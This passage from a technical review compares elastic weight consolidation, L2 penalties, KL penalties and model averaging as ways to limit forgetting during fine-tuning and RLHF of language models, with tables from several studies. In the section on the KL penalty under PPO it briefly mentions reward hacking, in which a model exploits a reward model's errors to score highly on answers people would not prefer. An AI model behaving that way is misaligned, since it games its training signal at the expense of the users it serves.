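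The approximation is accurate for small weight changes but can be inaccurate for large ones. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so that F = p(1 − p). At θ0 = 0, p is 0.5 and F is 0.25. If the weight moves by 0.2, the formula gives a divergence of 0.005, which is almost exactly right. If it moves by 4, the formula gives 2.0, but the true value is 1.3.

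### Estimating the Fisher information

The definition of F averages over outputs that the model generates, and researchers compute this average in different ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares them. The exact method computes a gradient for every possible output and weights its square by the output's probability. The sampled method draws one output for each input from the model's probabilities. The "empirical Fisher" uses the correct label from the data.

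If the one-weight model assigns probability 0.99 to the correct answer, "yes", the squared gradient is 0.01² = 0.0001 for "yes" and 0.99² ≈ 0.98 for "no".

- The exact method gives 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0099.
- The sampled method usually gives 0.0001 and, one time in a hundred, 0.98. It is right on average but noisy.
- The empirical Fisher gives 0.0001, about a hundredth of the exact value. It would match only if one in a hundred such questions really had the answer "no".

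Another shortcut averages the gradients over a batch of examples before squaring them. Gradients of +1 and −1 from two examples then cancel out, even though changing the weight would affect the model's predictions on both. Popular continual learning libraries use this shortcut, and van de Ven thinks it is probably the most common version in the literature.

He tested each version on two image datasets, each split into five tasks of two classes. The table shows each version's average final accuracy over 30 runs at its best λ, and its total training time on the harder dataset.

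| Version of F | Digits (MNIST) | Objects (CIFAR-10) | Seconds (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.1 | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exact, on 500 examples | 98.9 | 84.6 | 668 |
| Sampled | 99.1 | 83.8 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.1 | 83.3 | 817 |
| Empirical, batches of 128 | 99.1 | 83.4 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.4 | 69.5 | 627 |

Every version recovered most of what plain training lost. On CIFAR-10, the exact version beat the empirical one by 1.6 points, which van de Ven considers substantial. Each version had a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the evidence for a difference is moderate. The best λ varied far more than the accuracy did. On the digits, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Van de Ven advises against copying λ from another paper, and recommends saving time by using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula.

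That last recommendation is hard to follow with a language model, whose vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens. The exact method would need a separate gradient for each token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. Sampling labels from the model is the practical substitute, and it has an advantage that van de Ven's comparison did not cover. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fishers for Free?* that batching introduces no bias when the labels are sampled this way, provided one rescales the result. The cross terms between the gradients of independent samples, which do not belong in the estimate, cancel on average.

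### Reusing Adam's squared gradients

Adam already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and *Fishers for Free?* tests whether this average can replace a separate estimate of F. It differs from the empirical Fisher because Adam averages the gradients over a batch before squaring them and includes gradients from earlier steps, when the weights were different. Li, Dangel and colleagues corrected the overall scale by multiplying Adam's average by the number of examples used for the ordinary Fisher estimate. They then compared final accuracy on tests in which the network is told which task it faces.

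| Test | No penalty | Ordinary Fisher | Adam's record, rescaled | Adam's record, not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split digits | 95.93 | 99.59 | 98.59 | 98.85 |
| Shuffled digits | 78.17 | 94.55 | 94.47 | 92.05 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 61.82 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.53 |

Adam's rescaled record did slightly worse than the ordinary Fisher estimate in all three tests but kept most of its benefit. Without rescaling or retuning λ, the benefit disappeared on CIFAR-100. Computing the Fisher values took 1,246 seconds on CIFAR-100 and over four hours on the shuffled digits, while loading Adam's record took less than a second. In a harder version of the shuffled-digit test, where the network also had to work out which task it was given, Adam's record scored 29.6, compared with 48.3 for the ordinary Fisher estimate and 46.7 for no penalty.

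Some evidence from language models suggests that the record ranks weights sensibly. Li, Dangel and colleagues used it to choose which fine-tuned weights of BERT-large to keep, and reset the rest to their pretrained values. The average score was 82.3, compared with 82.4 using the ordinary Fisher and 73.2 using a random choice.

Adam's running average of squared gradients is attractive to a developer who pretrained the model because it summarizes gradients on the actual pretraining text. Outsiders can seldom use it, since developers rarely publish it with the weights. It also covers only the end of a run, roughly the last thousand steps at Adam's usual setting. If the anchor is an instruction-tuned model, the average left over from training reflects the instruction data rather than the pretraining text.

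### Choosing the old data

Without the pretraining text, a developer has to choose substitute data, and this choice determines which weights count as important. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly defines F on a reference distribution that represents the capabilities the model must retain. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) used exam-style questions from the MMLU benchmark, and they acknowledge that this choice still needs a theoretical justification.

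EWC may fail to protect a weight that matters only for something the substitute data leave out. If the substitute data are English exam questions, a weight that matters only for French translation has a Fisher value near zero, so EWC lets it change freely. An evaluation on similar exam questions would not reveal the damage to translation.

*AlphaToken* (2026), a method for weighting the tokens of training answers, estimates F without old data. It uses the prompts from the new training and samples outputs from the original model. An EWC penalty built this way would protect the model's behavior on the same prompts where training is meant to change it. Near the original weights θ0, it would resemble the KL penalty already used in RLHF, and it would offer little specific protection for skills that those prompts don't require.

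### Weights that act together

The diagonal approximation ignores how weights combine. If a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, all four entries of F can be 1. When one weight rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the output does not change, but the diagonal EWC penalty is 1 (with λ = 1). When both rise by 1, the diagonal penalty is still 1, while the penalty using all of F is 2. If a thousand such weights all rose by 1, the diagonal penalty would be a thousand times smaller than the full one.

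Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, measured the error of the diagonal approximation in an image generator small enough for its full Fisher matrix to fit in memory. The relative error was close to 1.0 at every noise level they tried, about the same as replacing the matrix with zeros. This error is computed over all the entries together, so it does not directly measure how wrong the penalty is in the directions that training moves the weights.

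Their repair penalizes movement only along the average gradient μ, in proportion to (μ·δ)². This takes no more computing resources than the diagonal version. Combined with replay of generated images, it more than halved forgetting on ImageNet-1k relative to their baselines, which included replay with diagonal EWC. Their theory relies on a diffusion model's gradients pointing in similar directions when its input is mostly noise. There is no such reason to expect this of a language model, since it predicts many different tokens in many different contexts.

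### Large changes and confident predictions

The Fisher information F describes the model only near θ0. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested how well it identifies unimportant weights by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on an Atari game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the values were informative about which weights mattered. But noise restricted to directions that should have no effect according to F did as much harm as the low-Fisher noise. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

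Confident predictions make this error worse. If training moves the one-weight model from p = 0.99 to p = 0.5, the true divergence is 0.64, but the quadratic formula predicts 0.10 with the exact F and 0.001 with the empirical Fisher. A confident, correct model therefore appears almost insensitive to changes in its weights, although further training can still destroy what it has learned.

When all the values in F are small, the penalty may have no effect. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports an EWC penalty of about one ten-thousandth of the main loss when F was estimated from a fully trained network. Estimating F earlier, at the tenth pass through the data, fixed this, though a larger λ might have worked too. For Gemma2, Šliogeris and colleagues tried values of λ from 100 to 10¹².

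A larger λ corrects the overall scale but not the balance between examples. With two possible outputs, the squared error at the output is 0.25 if the correct one has probability 0.5, and 0.000001 if it has probability 0.999. In language, many tokens are nearly certain, such as the second half of a long name. The empirical Fisher of a language model therefore probably reflects mostly the tokens the model predicts badly, including errors in the text. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) gave 5% of a small classifier's training examples the wrong label, and those examples supplied 78% of the total of the empirical Fisher values.

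Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, propose reversing the sign of the model's raw output scores while estimating F. A confident correct answer then looks like a confident mistake and produces a large gradient. They trained a model that reads images and text on four tasks in turn. By the end of training, accuracy on the second task, judging statements about pairs of photographs, had fallen from about 73% to 52% with ordinary EWC, and to 67% with the reversal. Accuracy on the final task was the same with both methods. They kept the training settings of an earlier benchmark, so some of the benefit may come from larger importance values making the whole penalty stronger.

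Wiest's results partly support that suspicion. When he chose λ separately for each method, the reversal scored lower than ordinary EWC on an image benchmark (56.9 against 59.8), the same on a language benchmark, and much higher on an image-segmentation task. His own fix divides each example's squared gradient by the squared size of its gradient at the model's outputs. In the one-weight example, this makes the importance 1 at any level of confidence, ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero.

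He then ran a stricter comparison, choosing λ on validation data before looking at test results. On images, his repair raised accuracy from 64.2 to 66.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1 points for the gain. For language, he trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA on three text tasks in every order.

| Method | Final average on the three text tasks |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 57.0 |
| EWC, empirical Fisher | 57.0 |
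| EWC, sampled Fisher | 57.6 |
| EWC with Wiest's repair | 56.9 |
| Training on all three tasks together | 63.9 |

This model did lose several points to forgetting, and none of these penalties recovered much of the loss. They might do better in another test, since Wiest estimated importance from only 64 examples per task and tried five values of λ. The test also measured only the three new tasks, not Qwen's earlier skills. Still, it is the most direct comparison of these methods on a language model, and it gives no reason to expect the gains on images to carry over.

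### Memory

In addition to the anchor, EWC has to store a Fisher value for every trainable weight. With 8 billion weights and 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, the costs are:

| What is stored | Memory |
|---|---|
| Anchor θ0 | 16 GB |
| Fisher values | 16 GB |
| Total for EWC | 32 GB |
| Total for plain L2 | 16 GB |

A common setup for training all the weights already needs about 128 GB: 16 for the weights, 16 for their gradients, 64 for Adam's two running averages in 32-bit numbers and 32 for a more precise copy of the weights. EWC adds about a quarter to this total, which excludes the memory for the text being processed. In RLHF, EWC can add less, because the KL penalty usually requires a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model, which can also serve as the anchor. With LoRA, the anchor and the Fisher values cover only the added weights, so they take little memory.

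Storing the Fisher values in standard 16-bit floating point rounds anything below about 0.00000003 to zero, which would remove the protection from many weights. The bfloat16 format is the same size and has a far wider range, but it keeps only two or three significant digits.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that the sum of two quadratic penalties is also a quadratic penalty, so a developer can protect several earlier stages of training with one anchor and one set of importance values, rather than storing a separate anchor and set for each stage. Each weight's merged anchor value is the average of its old anchor values, weighted by the corresponding Fisher values.

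## What happens to reward and skills when the penalty is turned up during alignment?

In theory, a weak penalty should be cheap and a strong one expensive. Take one weight with its anchor at 0, a new loss of ½(θ − 1)² and an old loss of ½θ², so that both tasks have the same curvature. The weight settles at 1/(1 + λ):

| λ | Where the weight settles | Share of the possible improvement on the new task | Share of the damage to the old task avoided |
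|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 99% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 17% | 99% |

At λ = 0.1 the penalty lowers the old loss while barely raising the new one, because the new loss is nearly flat around its minimum and the old loss is still steep there. The trade-off may be less favorable in alignment training. If a developer stops RLHF while the reward is still climbing, the new loss is not flat at that point, and even a weak penalty reduces the reward. How much old skill the penalty preserves for a given loss of reward therefore has to be measured by experiment.

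### The main comparison

The main experiment is in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* by Lin and colleagues, first posted in 2023 and presented at EMNLP in 2024. Their anchor θ0 was OpenLLaMA-3B after instruction tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chatbot conversations. For alignment they used HH-RLHF, whose human rankings cover both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Lin and colleagues also tried PPO and DPO, but they tested the remedies for forgetting mainly with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They ran ten rounds. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was trained on the highest-reward answer to each prompt. They plotted reward against three groups of old skills: commonsense question answering, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

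As a shortcut for the penalty experiments, they ran the rounds once without any penalty until the reward was fairly stable, and saved the winning answers. They then fine-tuned from θ0 on those answers, adding the penalty to the ordinary next-token loss. Meta had done something similar with Llama 2, collecting answers only from the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, and training the smaller models on them.

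These are the main methods and the settings that they tried:

| Method | What the dial controls | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Number of rounds completed, out of ten | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| L1 penalty toward θ0 | λ | 0.04, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 1 |
| L2 penalty toward θ0 | λ | 0.01, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.1 |
| Distillation | Weight of a penalty on changes in the model's outputs | 0.00001, 0.001, 0.1 |
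| LoRA | Rank, which sets the size of the added matrices | 16 to 512 |
| Model averaging | α | From 0 to 1 |

They also tried a moving average, which averages the weights during training instead of once at the end.

The rank LoRA needed depended on where its weights were added. Lin and colleagues needed rank 512 to reach a reasonable reward when they added weights only to the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Rank 16 was enough when they also added weights to the attention blocks, which combine information across tokens. A low-rank update can therefore fail to learn the new task for reasons that have little to do with how well it preserves performance on old ones.

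### Where the curves lie

The penalties reduced the alignment tax, the loss of old skills during alignment, but they also lowered reward, as did the other remedies. Model averaging had the best Pareto front overall. It generally kept more of the old skills at a given reward than the L1 and L2 penalties or the moving average did.

Lin and colleagues published this comparison as plotted curves without a table of scores, so it shows the order of the methods more reliably than the size of the gaps between them.

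They also report that averaging at α = 0.2 reduced the alignment tax without lowering the reward. This is hard to interpret because, in the usual formula, (1−α)θ0 + αθ, α = 0.2 means that four fifths of the mixture comes from the model before RLHF, and it would be surprising if such a mixture kept all of the reward. The 0.2 may instead be the share of the old weights, in which case the finding resembles the second row of the table at the start of this section, where a small step back toward the anchor barely lowers the reward.

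*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reports a less favorable result for plain averaging. Interpolating between the weights before and after RLHF reduced the alignment tax but also lowered reward. The two findings are compatible if the loss of reward is negligible for a small step back toward the pre-RLHF weights and grows with a larger one.

Averaging is also easier to tune than a penalty, which affects the comparison. After one RLHF run, a developer can compute and test any number of mixtures, while each penalty strength needs its own training run. Lin and colleagues tried five values of λ for each penalty, and those for L2 cover only a factor of ten, so a better value may lie between or outside the ones they tried.

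### The penalty never acted inside the loop

The penalized runs trained on saved answers, so they were supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The difference matters because each round of reinforcement learning starts from the model the last round produced. A penalty would keep that model closer to its pretrained weights, so it would generate different answers for the next round to train on.

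A toy calculation shows how much this can change the effect of λ. Suppose one weight, θ, starts at 0, and in every round the winning answers correspond to a target weight one unit higher than that of the model that wrote them. Each round of training minimizes ½(θ − target)² + (λ/2)θ². Without a penalty, the targets over ten rounds are 1 through 10. The table shows the final weight when the penalty acts in every round and when it acts only in a final run on the ten saved targets.

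| λ | Penalty in all ten rounds | Penalty only when retraining on saved answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.75 |

With λ = 0.1, the penalty reduces the distance the model moves by 39% inside the loop but by only 9% in retraining. The loop repeatedly moves the model from its current position, so the penalty's effects accumulate. The λ values in Lin and colleagues' experiment are therefore a poor guide to which values would suit PPO, or even rejection sampling with a penalty in each round.

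The toy example has only one weight, so it can't show whether the whole trade-off curve would move, or in which direction. A penalized model in the loop would learn from answers closer to its own, which might disturb its old skills less, but the model might also find fewer high-reward answers to learn from.

Some of averaging's lead over the penalties may also come from the model it started from. In the first row, retraining on all the saved answers ends at a reward of 5.5, compared with 10 for the original loop, because the saved answers include those from early rounds. Lin and colleagues describe the endpoint for averaging only as "the model after RLHF". If they meant the model that came out of the ten rounds, it may have had a higher reward than any retrained copy could reach. Early stopping has a similar complication, since its results came from the original rounds and not from retraining.

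### Replay

Lin and colleagues next compared averaging with replay, which they could do because OpenLLaMA's pretraining data are public. For replay, they added between a quarter and four times as much pretraining text as alignment data.

Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension, but averaging did better on commonsense questions and translation. This surprised Lin and colleagues because only replay had access to the pretraining data. They explain the result by saying that a small sample of that data represents some abilities poorly. They say the largest replay sample covered about 0.03% of the pretraining data, but by their own figures that is the ratio of the alignment data (400 million tokens) to the pretraining data (1.2 trillion). A replay sample four times the size of the alignment data would be about 0.13%, which is still very small.

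The figure of 400 million tokens is puzzling. Ten rounds of 2,048 winning answers make 20,480 examples. Even if each example filled OpenLLaMA's context limit of 2,048 tokens, the total would be 42 million tokens. The amount of replayed text may have been much smaller than 400 million tokens, or the training set much larger than the description of the rounds implies. Either way, the result is weak evidence against replay on a larger scale.

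Replay was also the only method in this comparison that used text from before instruction tuning. If instruction tuning had already damaged reading comprehension, as it lowered GPT-3's zero-shot score on DROP, that text could help repair it, while a penalty would only pull the model back toward the damaged level at θ0. That may be why reading comprehension was the exception.

The InstructGPT results were more favorable to replay, but Ouyang and colleagues did not test averaging, so their results don't contradict Lin and colleagues' ranking.

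### The KL penalty under PPO

With the KL penalty included, the reward in Lin and colleagues' PPO runs for an answer a to a prompt x was

r(x, a) − η log [π(a|x) / π0(a|x)]

where π(a|x) is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, π0(a|x) is the probability under the model at θ0, and η is the strength of the penalty. If the current model is 20 times as likely as the old one to give an answer, the logarithm is about 3. With η = 0.1, the model then loses 0.3 from its reward for that answer. Averaged over the answers that the current model writes, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the old model.

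Lin and colleagues compared averaging with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A stronger KL penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. This agrees with what Ouyang and colleagues found with much stronger KL penalties.

Between 0.05 and 0.3, a smaller KL penalty led to a higher final reward. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached the reward it got at 0.05. It would suddenly refuse to answer or stop in the middle of a sentence. Lin and colleagues saw this pattern across more than 20 runs. They tried several repairs, including restarting from a model three rounds before the collapse, but training remained fragile. In PPO, some pull toward the starting model can therefore increase the reward by keeping training stable, and the trade-off in the first table applies only once training is stable. These runs don't show whether a weight-space penalty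 would provide the same stability.

The KL penalty probably protects old skills poorly because it is computed only on answers to the alignment prompts. Marek and colleagues got good results with KL penalties on other text, which suggests that the problem is the choice of text and not KL divergence itself. A weight-space penalty does not depend on the prompts in this way, which is one reason it might protect skills that alignment training never exercises.

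*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a way both to preserve prior knowledge and to limit reward hacking, in which the model exploits the reward model's errors to get high scores for answers that people would not prefer. A drop in reward on a plot of reward against old skill is therefore not always a loss for users. If a penalty lowers the average reward from 10 to 9 only because the model stops giving answers that the reward model had scored too highly, users have lost nothing. Lin and colleagues compared penalties using reward-model scores, so their comparison may overstate how much stronger penalties reduce real helpfulness, and the same caution applies to averaging.

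### Further limits of the comparison

Lin and colleagues cite elastic weight consolidation as an earlier remedy for forgetting but did not test it. Both of their weight-space penalties treat all weights alike, so their plots show only that averaging beat uniform penalties. A Fisher-weighted penalty might have done better than the uniform ones, given the right old data, or no better, as in Wiest's experiments with Qwen.

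All the penalties pulled toward the instruction-tuned model, so the results don't show what happens when a penalty keeps a model close to its pretrained weights during instruction tuning.

The printed formula for the penalized runs appears to have a sign error. In it, training maximizes the reward plus λ times the distance from θ0, which would encourage the model to move away from θ0. The description of the experiments correctly adds the penalty to a loss that training minimizes, so the mistake is probably only in the formula.

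The penalty strengths are also hard to carry over to another model. Suppose the gradient of the new loss has a total length of 1, a common ceiling in training code, spread evenly over three billion weights. Its size at each weight is then about 0.00002. An L1 penalty on the unscaled sum of the absolute changes, with λ = 0.04, would pull on each weight about 2,000 times as hard and hold nearly all of them at their anchor values. Either the code scales the penalty down, or the L1 runs hardly trained at all.

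The alignment method may also matter. For a given reward, rejection-sampling fine-tuning consistently preserved more of the model's old skills than DPO did. Lin and colleagues call this comparison unfair because DPO does not optimize the reward directly, but the result suggests that the curves for the penalties could look different under DPO.

Lin and colleagues' evidence on weight-space penalties comes from OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model from 2023. They extended their work on averaging to Mistral-7B, including a version that mixes different layers in different proportions, and GPT-4 was among the judges.

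### Later work on preference and reinforcement learning

A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that added an L2 or Fisher-weighted penalty to RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning with checkable answers and reported both reward and old skills at several penalty strengths. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović came closest by using an L2 penalty with a form of DPO, but the penalty was too weak to settle the question.

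Researchers who train agents for other purposes routinely add EWC to PPO, so the gap is not due to any technical difficulty. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) describes the combination as a common benchmark in continual reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a series of tasks. The combined loss is PPO's loss on the current task plus one EWC penalty for each earlier task, anchored at the weights from the end of that task. The training program has to know when one task ends and the next begins. Storing a separate set of Fisher values for each task caused no trouble with at most 15 tasks in a series, and a variant called Online EWC keeps a single running set.

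An agent's earlier tasks are distinct, and its developer can rerun each one to estimate F, whereas a language model's developer has to choose which old data to use. The results with agents show that the penalty can work with PPO, but not that it would preserve a language model's translation or reading skills without giving up too much reward.

Language-model developers have mostly relied on output penalties instead, often using two kinds at once. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* explains that a KL penalty measured from a fixed reference model limits the total change during training, while a second one, measured from the model at the latest update, can keep each step small. PPO's usual limit on update size serves the same purpose as the second penalty. Small steps alone don't prevent forgetting. A weight that moves by 0.001 in the same direction a thousand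 times has moved by 1, and a penalty measured from the latest model doesn't take into account where the weight began.

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers has inherited the fixed reference. According to *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025), the standard algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and each answer gets an advantage:

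(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. This gives each right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The objective also subtracts a KL penalty for drifting from the reference model.

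A developer could subtract (λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖² from the same objective. The effect would depend on how many questions the model can still learn from. When all eight answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the group's rewards don't move the weights, but the penalty still pulls them toward θ0. As the model masters its training questions, this happens in more groups, and the same λ would pull the weights back harder relative to the remaining reward signal. A fixed penalty might therefore undo some of the progress late in a run, unless the developer lowers λ or supplies harder questions. This is a prediction from the formula, and it would be easy to test.

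*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* tests a method that resembles a weight-space penalty but applies weight averaging during training instead. At each step, its optimizer combines the gradient with the difference between the instruction-tuned and pretrained weights, to increase reward while still moving the weights in the direction that instruction tuning took. An L2 penalty, by contrast, pulls the weights back toward θ0 whichever way they have moved. The method increased reward and reduced the alignment tax in Qwen and LLaMA models with 1.8 to 8 billion weights, under both DPO and KTO, a related method that learns from single answers labeled good or bad. These results make it more plausible that a constraint on weights can help when it acts throughout preference training, but they don't show that a plain distance penalty would.

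*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tackles forgetting in safety training, whether by supervised fine-tuning or DPO, with a limit on the direction of each update. It uses a loss on reference data as a stand-in for general ability. If g is the gradient of that loss and H its curvature, a change δ in the weights alters the loss by about

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

EWC penalizes an approximation of the second term. The safety method controls the first by projecting updates to be orthogonal to g. Which term matters more depends on how far the weights move. For a single weight with g = 0.1 and H = 1, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.001 through the first term and 0.00005 through the second, while a change of 1 contributes 0.1 and 0.5. Since g is rarely zero for a language model, the first term, which EWC ignores, may well dominate early in alignment. Over a long run, the second can overtake it unless the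 safety method keeps remeasuring g.

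## What have other studies of fine-tuned language models found?

Most tests of weight-space penalties on language models use ordinary fine-tuning without a reward model, which is fairly close to instruction tuning but less like RLHF. One of these tests, by Šliogeris and colleagues, varied the penalty strength over a far wider range than Lin and colleagues did.

### Teaching Gemma2 Lithuanian

Šliogeris and colleagues wanted to improve the Lithuanian of Gemma2-2B-it, an instruction-tuned Google model with 2 billion weights, without damaging what it could do in English. They trained all of its weights to predict the next token on the first tenth of the Lithuanian part of CulturaX, a collection of web pages. They used EWC to penalize moving the weights away from the released instruction-tuned model, with Fisher values from MMLU exam questions. They tried λ = 0, 10², 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹², and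 each run took about four hours of computing.

The researchers tested each model on seven benchmarks in both languages. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. One perplexity test used question-and-answer pairs in both languages. In another, a separate Lithuanian model, LT-Llama2-13B, scored the text that Gemma2 wrote.

The results, which they plotted rather than tabulated, fall into three ranges:

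- **No penalty.** Accuracy dropped significantly, often to below its starting level. Šliogeris and colleagues suspect that a sample of ordinary web pages was too narrow to improve a model trained on much larger and more varied data.
- **λ from 10² to about 10¹¹.** The penalty reduced forgetting in English on all seven benchmarks, and it improved Lithuanian results on five of them.
- **λ above about 10¹¹.** Accuracy was almost the same as before training, probably because the weights had hardly moved.

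The English scores alone can't distinguish the last two ranges, since a frozen model also keeps its English ability. The Lithuanian results make the middle range interesting. A penalty would normally slow the learning of a new language, but these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning as well as Lithuanian. A model that loses the ability to answer science questions will do worse on them in any language.

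The boundary at 10¹¹ is only a rough estimate, because there were no runs between 10⁹ and 10¹². The result for grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) is also based on few values of λ. CulturaX contains little mathematics, and Gemma2 lost much of its mathematical ability when the penalty was weak but kept it when λ was above 10⁶. The only tested values above 10⁶ were 10⁹ and 10¹², and at 10¹² the model was frozen. The evidence that EWC can preserve mathematics while the model still learns Lithuanian therefore comes mainly from the run at 10⁹.

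That run may also have reduced the model's fluency. Gemma2's Lithuanian answers had surprisingly low perplexity when λ was below 10⁹, and perplexity tended to rise as λ increased. By this measure, the most fluent runs had λ of 10⁶ or less, while the runs that preserved mathematics had λ of 10⁹ or more. The best compromise may lie between these values, in a range nobody has tested. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of fluency, though, because repetitive text is also easy to predict.

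The study compared EWC only with training without a penalty. A plain L2 penalty or a lower learning rate might have worked just as well. The study used a learning rate of 0.0002, which is high for training all of a model's weights. Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare EWC with other methods.

One study used MMLU both to decide which weights to protect and to test the result, so a good MMLU score after training is weak evidence that the model kept its other skills. GSM8K is a better test, although it isn't entirely separate because MMLU also includes some school mathematics.

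### A plain L2 penalty in mathematics training

The best result for a uniform penalty comes from a paper about a different method. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing how much each training example counts rather than restricting the model's weights. Its method, FLOW, measures the pretrained model's loss ℓ on each example, then multiplies that example's contribution to training by exp(−ℓ/τ), where τ is the median loss. An example with zero loss is multiplied by 1, one with the median loss by 0.37, and one with twice the median loss by 0.14. The model learns mostly from examples on which the pretrained model's loss was already low, which should require smaller changes.

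Their comparison includes an L2 penalty toward the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned the pretrained models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 395,000 mathematics problems with worked answers, then tested them on GSM8K. They measured forgetting with commonsense questions, MMLU and MBPP, a Python programming test. The "general" columns below give the mean of those three scores.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B: general | Gemma 2 2B: GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B: general | Llama 3.2 3B: GSM8K |
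|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.1 | 24.5 | 48.9 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.2 | 63.4 | 37.9 | 67.0 |
| L2 penalty | 43.4 | 62.9 | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 41.9 | 60.4 | 46.0 | 63.8 |
| Model averaging, α = 0.5 | 44.3 | 53.3 | 47.5 | 57.0 |
| FLOW | 44.6 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 65.6 |

The L2 penalty prevented about three quarters of the drop in general score in both models, and GSM8K scores fell by only 0.5 points in Gemma and 0.1 in Llama. The largest benefit was in programming, where ordinary fine-tuning cut Llama's MBPP score from 38.0 to 17.8, while the penalized model scored 33.6. The penalty also beat LoRA on both measures for both models, though only slightly on Llama's general score.

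This result is consistent with the one-weight example when the penalty is weak and the new loss is nearly flat at the end of training. Fine-tuning on a large set of similar problems may end with a flatter loss than RLHF does, so the penalty's small harm to performance here may not carry over to reward in RLHF.

Averaging kept about a point more general skill than the L2 penalty but scored roughly ten points lower on GSM8K. An equal mixture of pretrained and fine-tuned weights is a strong setting, and a larger share of fine-tuned weights might have matched the penalty better. Sanyal and colleagues rank the methods by their mean score over old and new skills, which puts the L2 penalty ahead of averaging.

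The same ranking reverses in their image experiments. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet, on six other image datasets. These are its accuracies on the old task and, averaged over the six datasets, on the new ones:

| Method | ImageNet | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.9 | 91.8 |
| L2 penalty | 44.8 | 91.6 |
| Model averaging | 61.7 | 81.4 |

ImageNet accuracy was 79.0 before fine-tuning, so the penalty prevented less than a fifth of the drop in accuracy. It lowered accuracy on the new datasets by only 0.2 points, which suggests that a stronger penalty was worth trying. Averaging has the better combined score here, but the comparison is between a very weak penalty and heavy averaging.

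The language experiments' comparison of FLOW with the L2 penalty has a similar weakness. In both models, FLOW kept about 1.2 points more general skill than the L2 penalty but scored lower on GSM8K, by 0.3 points in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. A slightly larger λ might have given the L2 penalty much the same result. A practical advantage of FLOW is that the median loss sets its strength automatically. Combining the two methods on Gemma gave 44.5 on general skill and 62.0 on GSM8K, both slightly below FLOW alone.

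### Learning several human preferences in turn

Two papers apply both L2 and EWC to alignment data, but they study a different kind of forgetting, in which a model loses earlier human preferences as it learns new ones. The first is *COPR* by Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024). The second, also called *COPR* (2024), covers the same method and repeats the comparison with some changes. Both train Llama-7B on three tasks in order: helpful and harmless answers (HH-RLHF), summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), and positive endings for film reviews (IMDB). Separate scoring models rate the results between 0 and 1.

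For the penalty baselines, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the answer that people liked best for each prompt. The L2 version penalizes distance from the weights at the end of the previous task, so the reference weights change with each task. The EWC version takes its Fisher values from the earlier tasks. Neither experiment measures changes in skills such as translation, so "old skill" here means an earlier preference task.

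The second paper reports each model's final scores and how far its scores on the two earlier tasks fell after it had learned them. The first column below is the sum of the final scores and these drops.

| Method | First two tasks, just after learning each | First two tasks, at the end | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.815 | 0.772 | 0.580 |
| Fine-tuning with L2 | 0.796 | 0.772 | 0.640 |
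| Fine-tuning with EWC | 0.795 | 0.782 | 0.645 |
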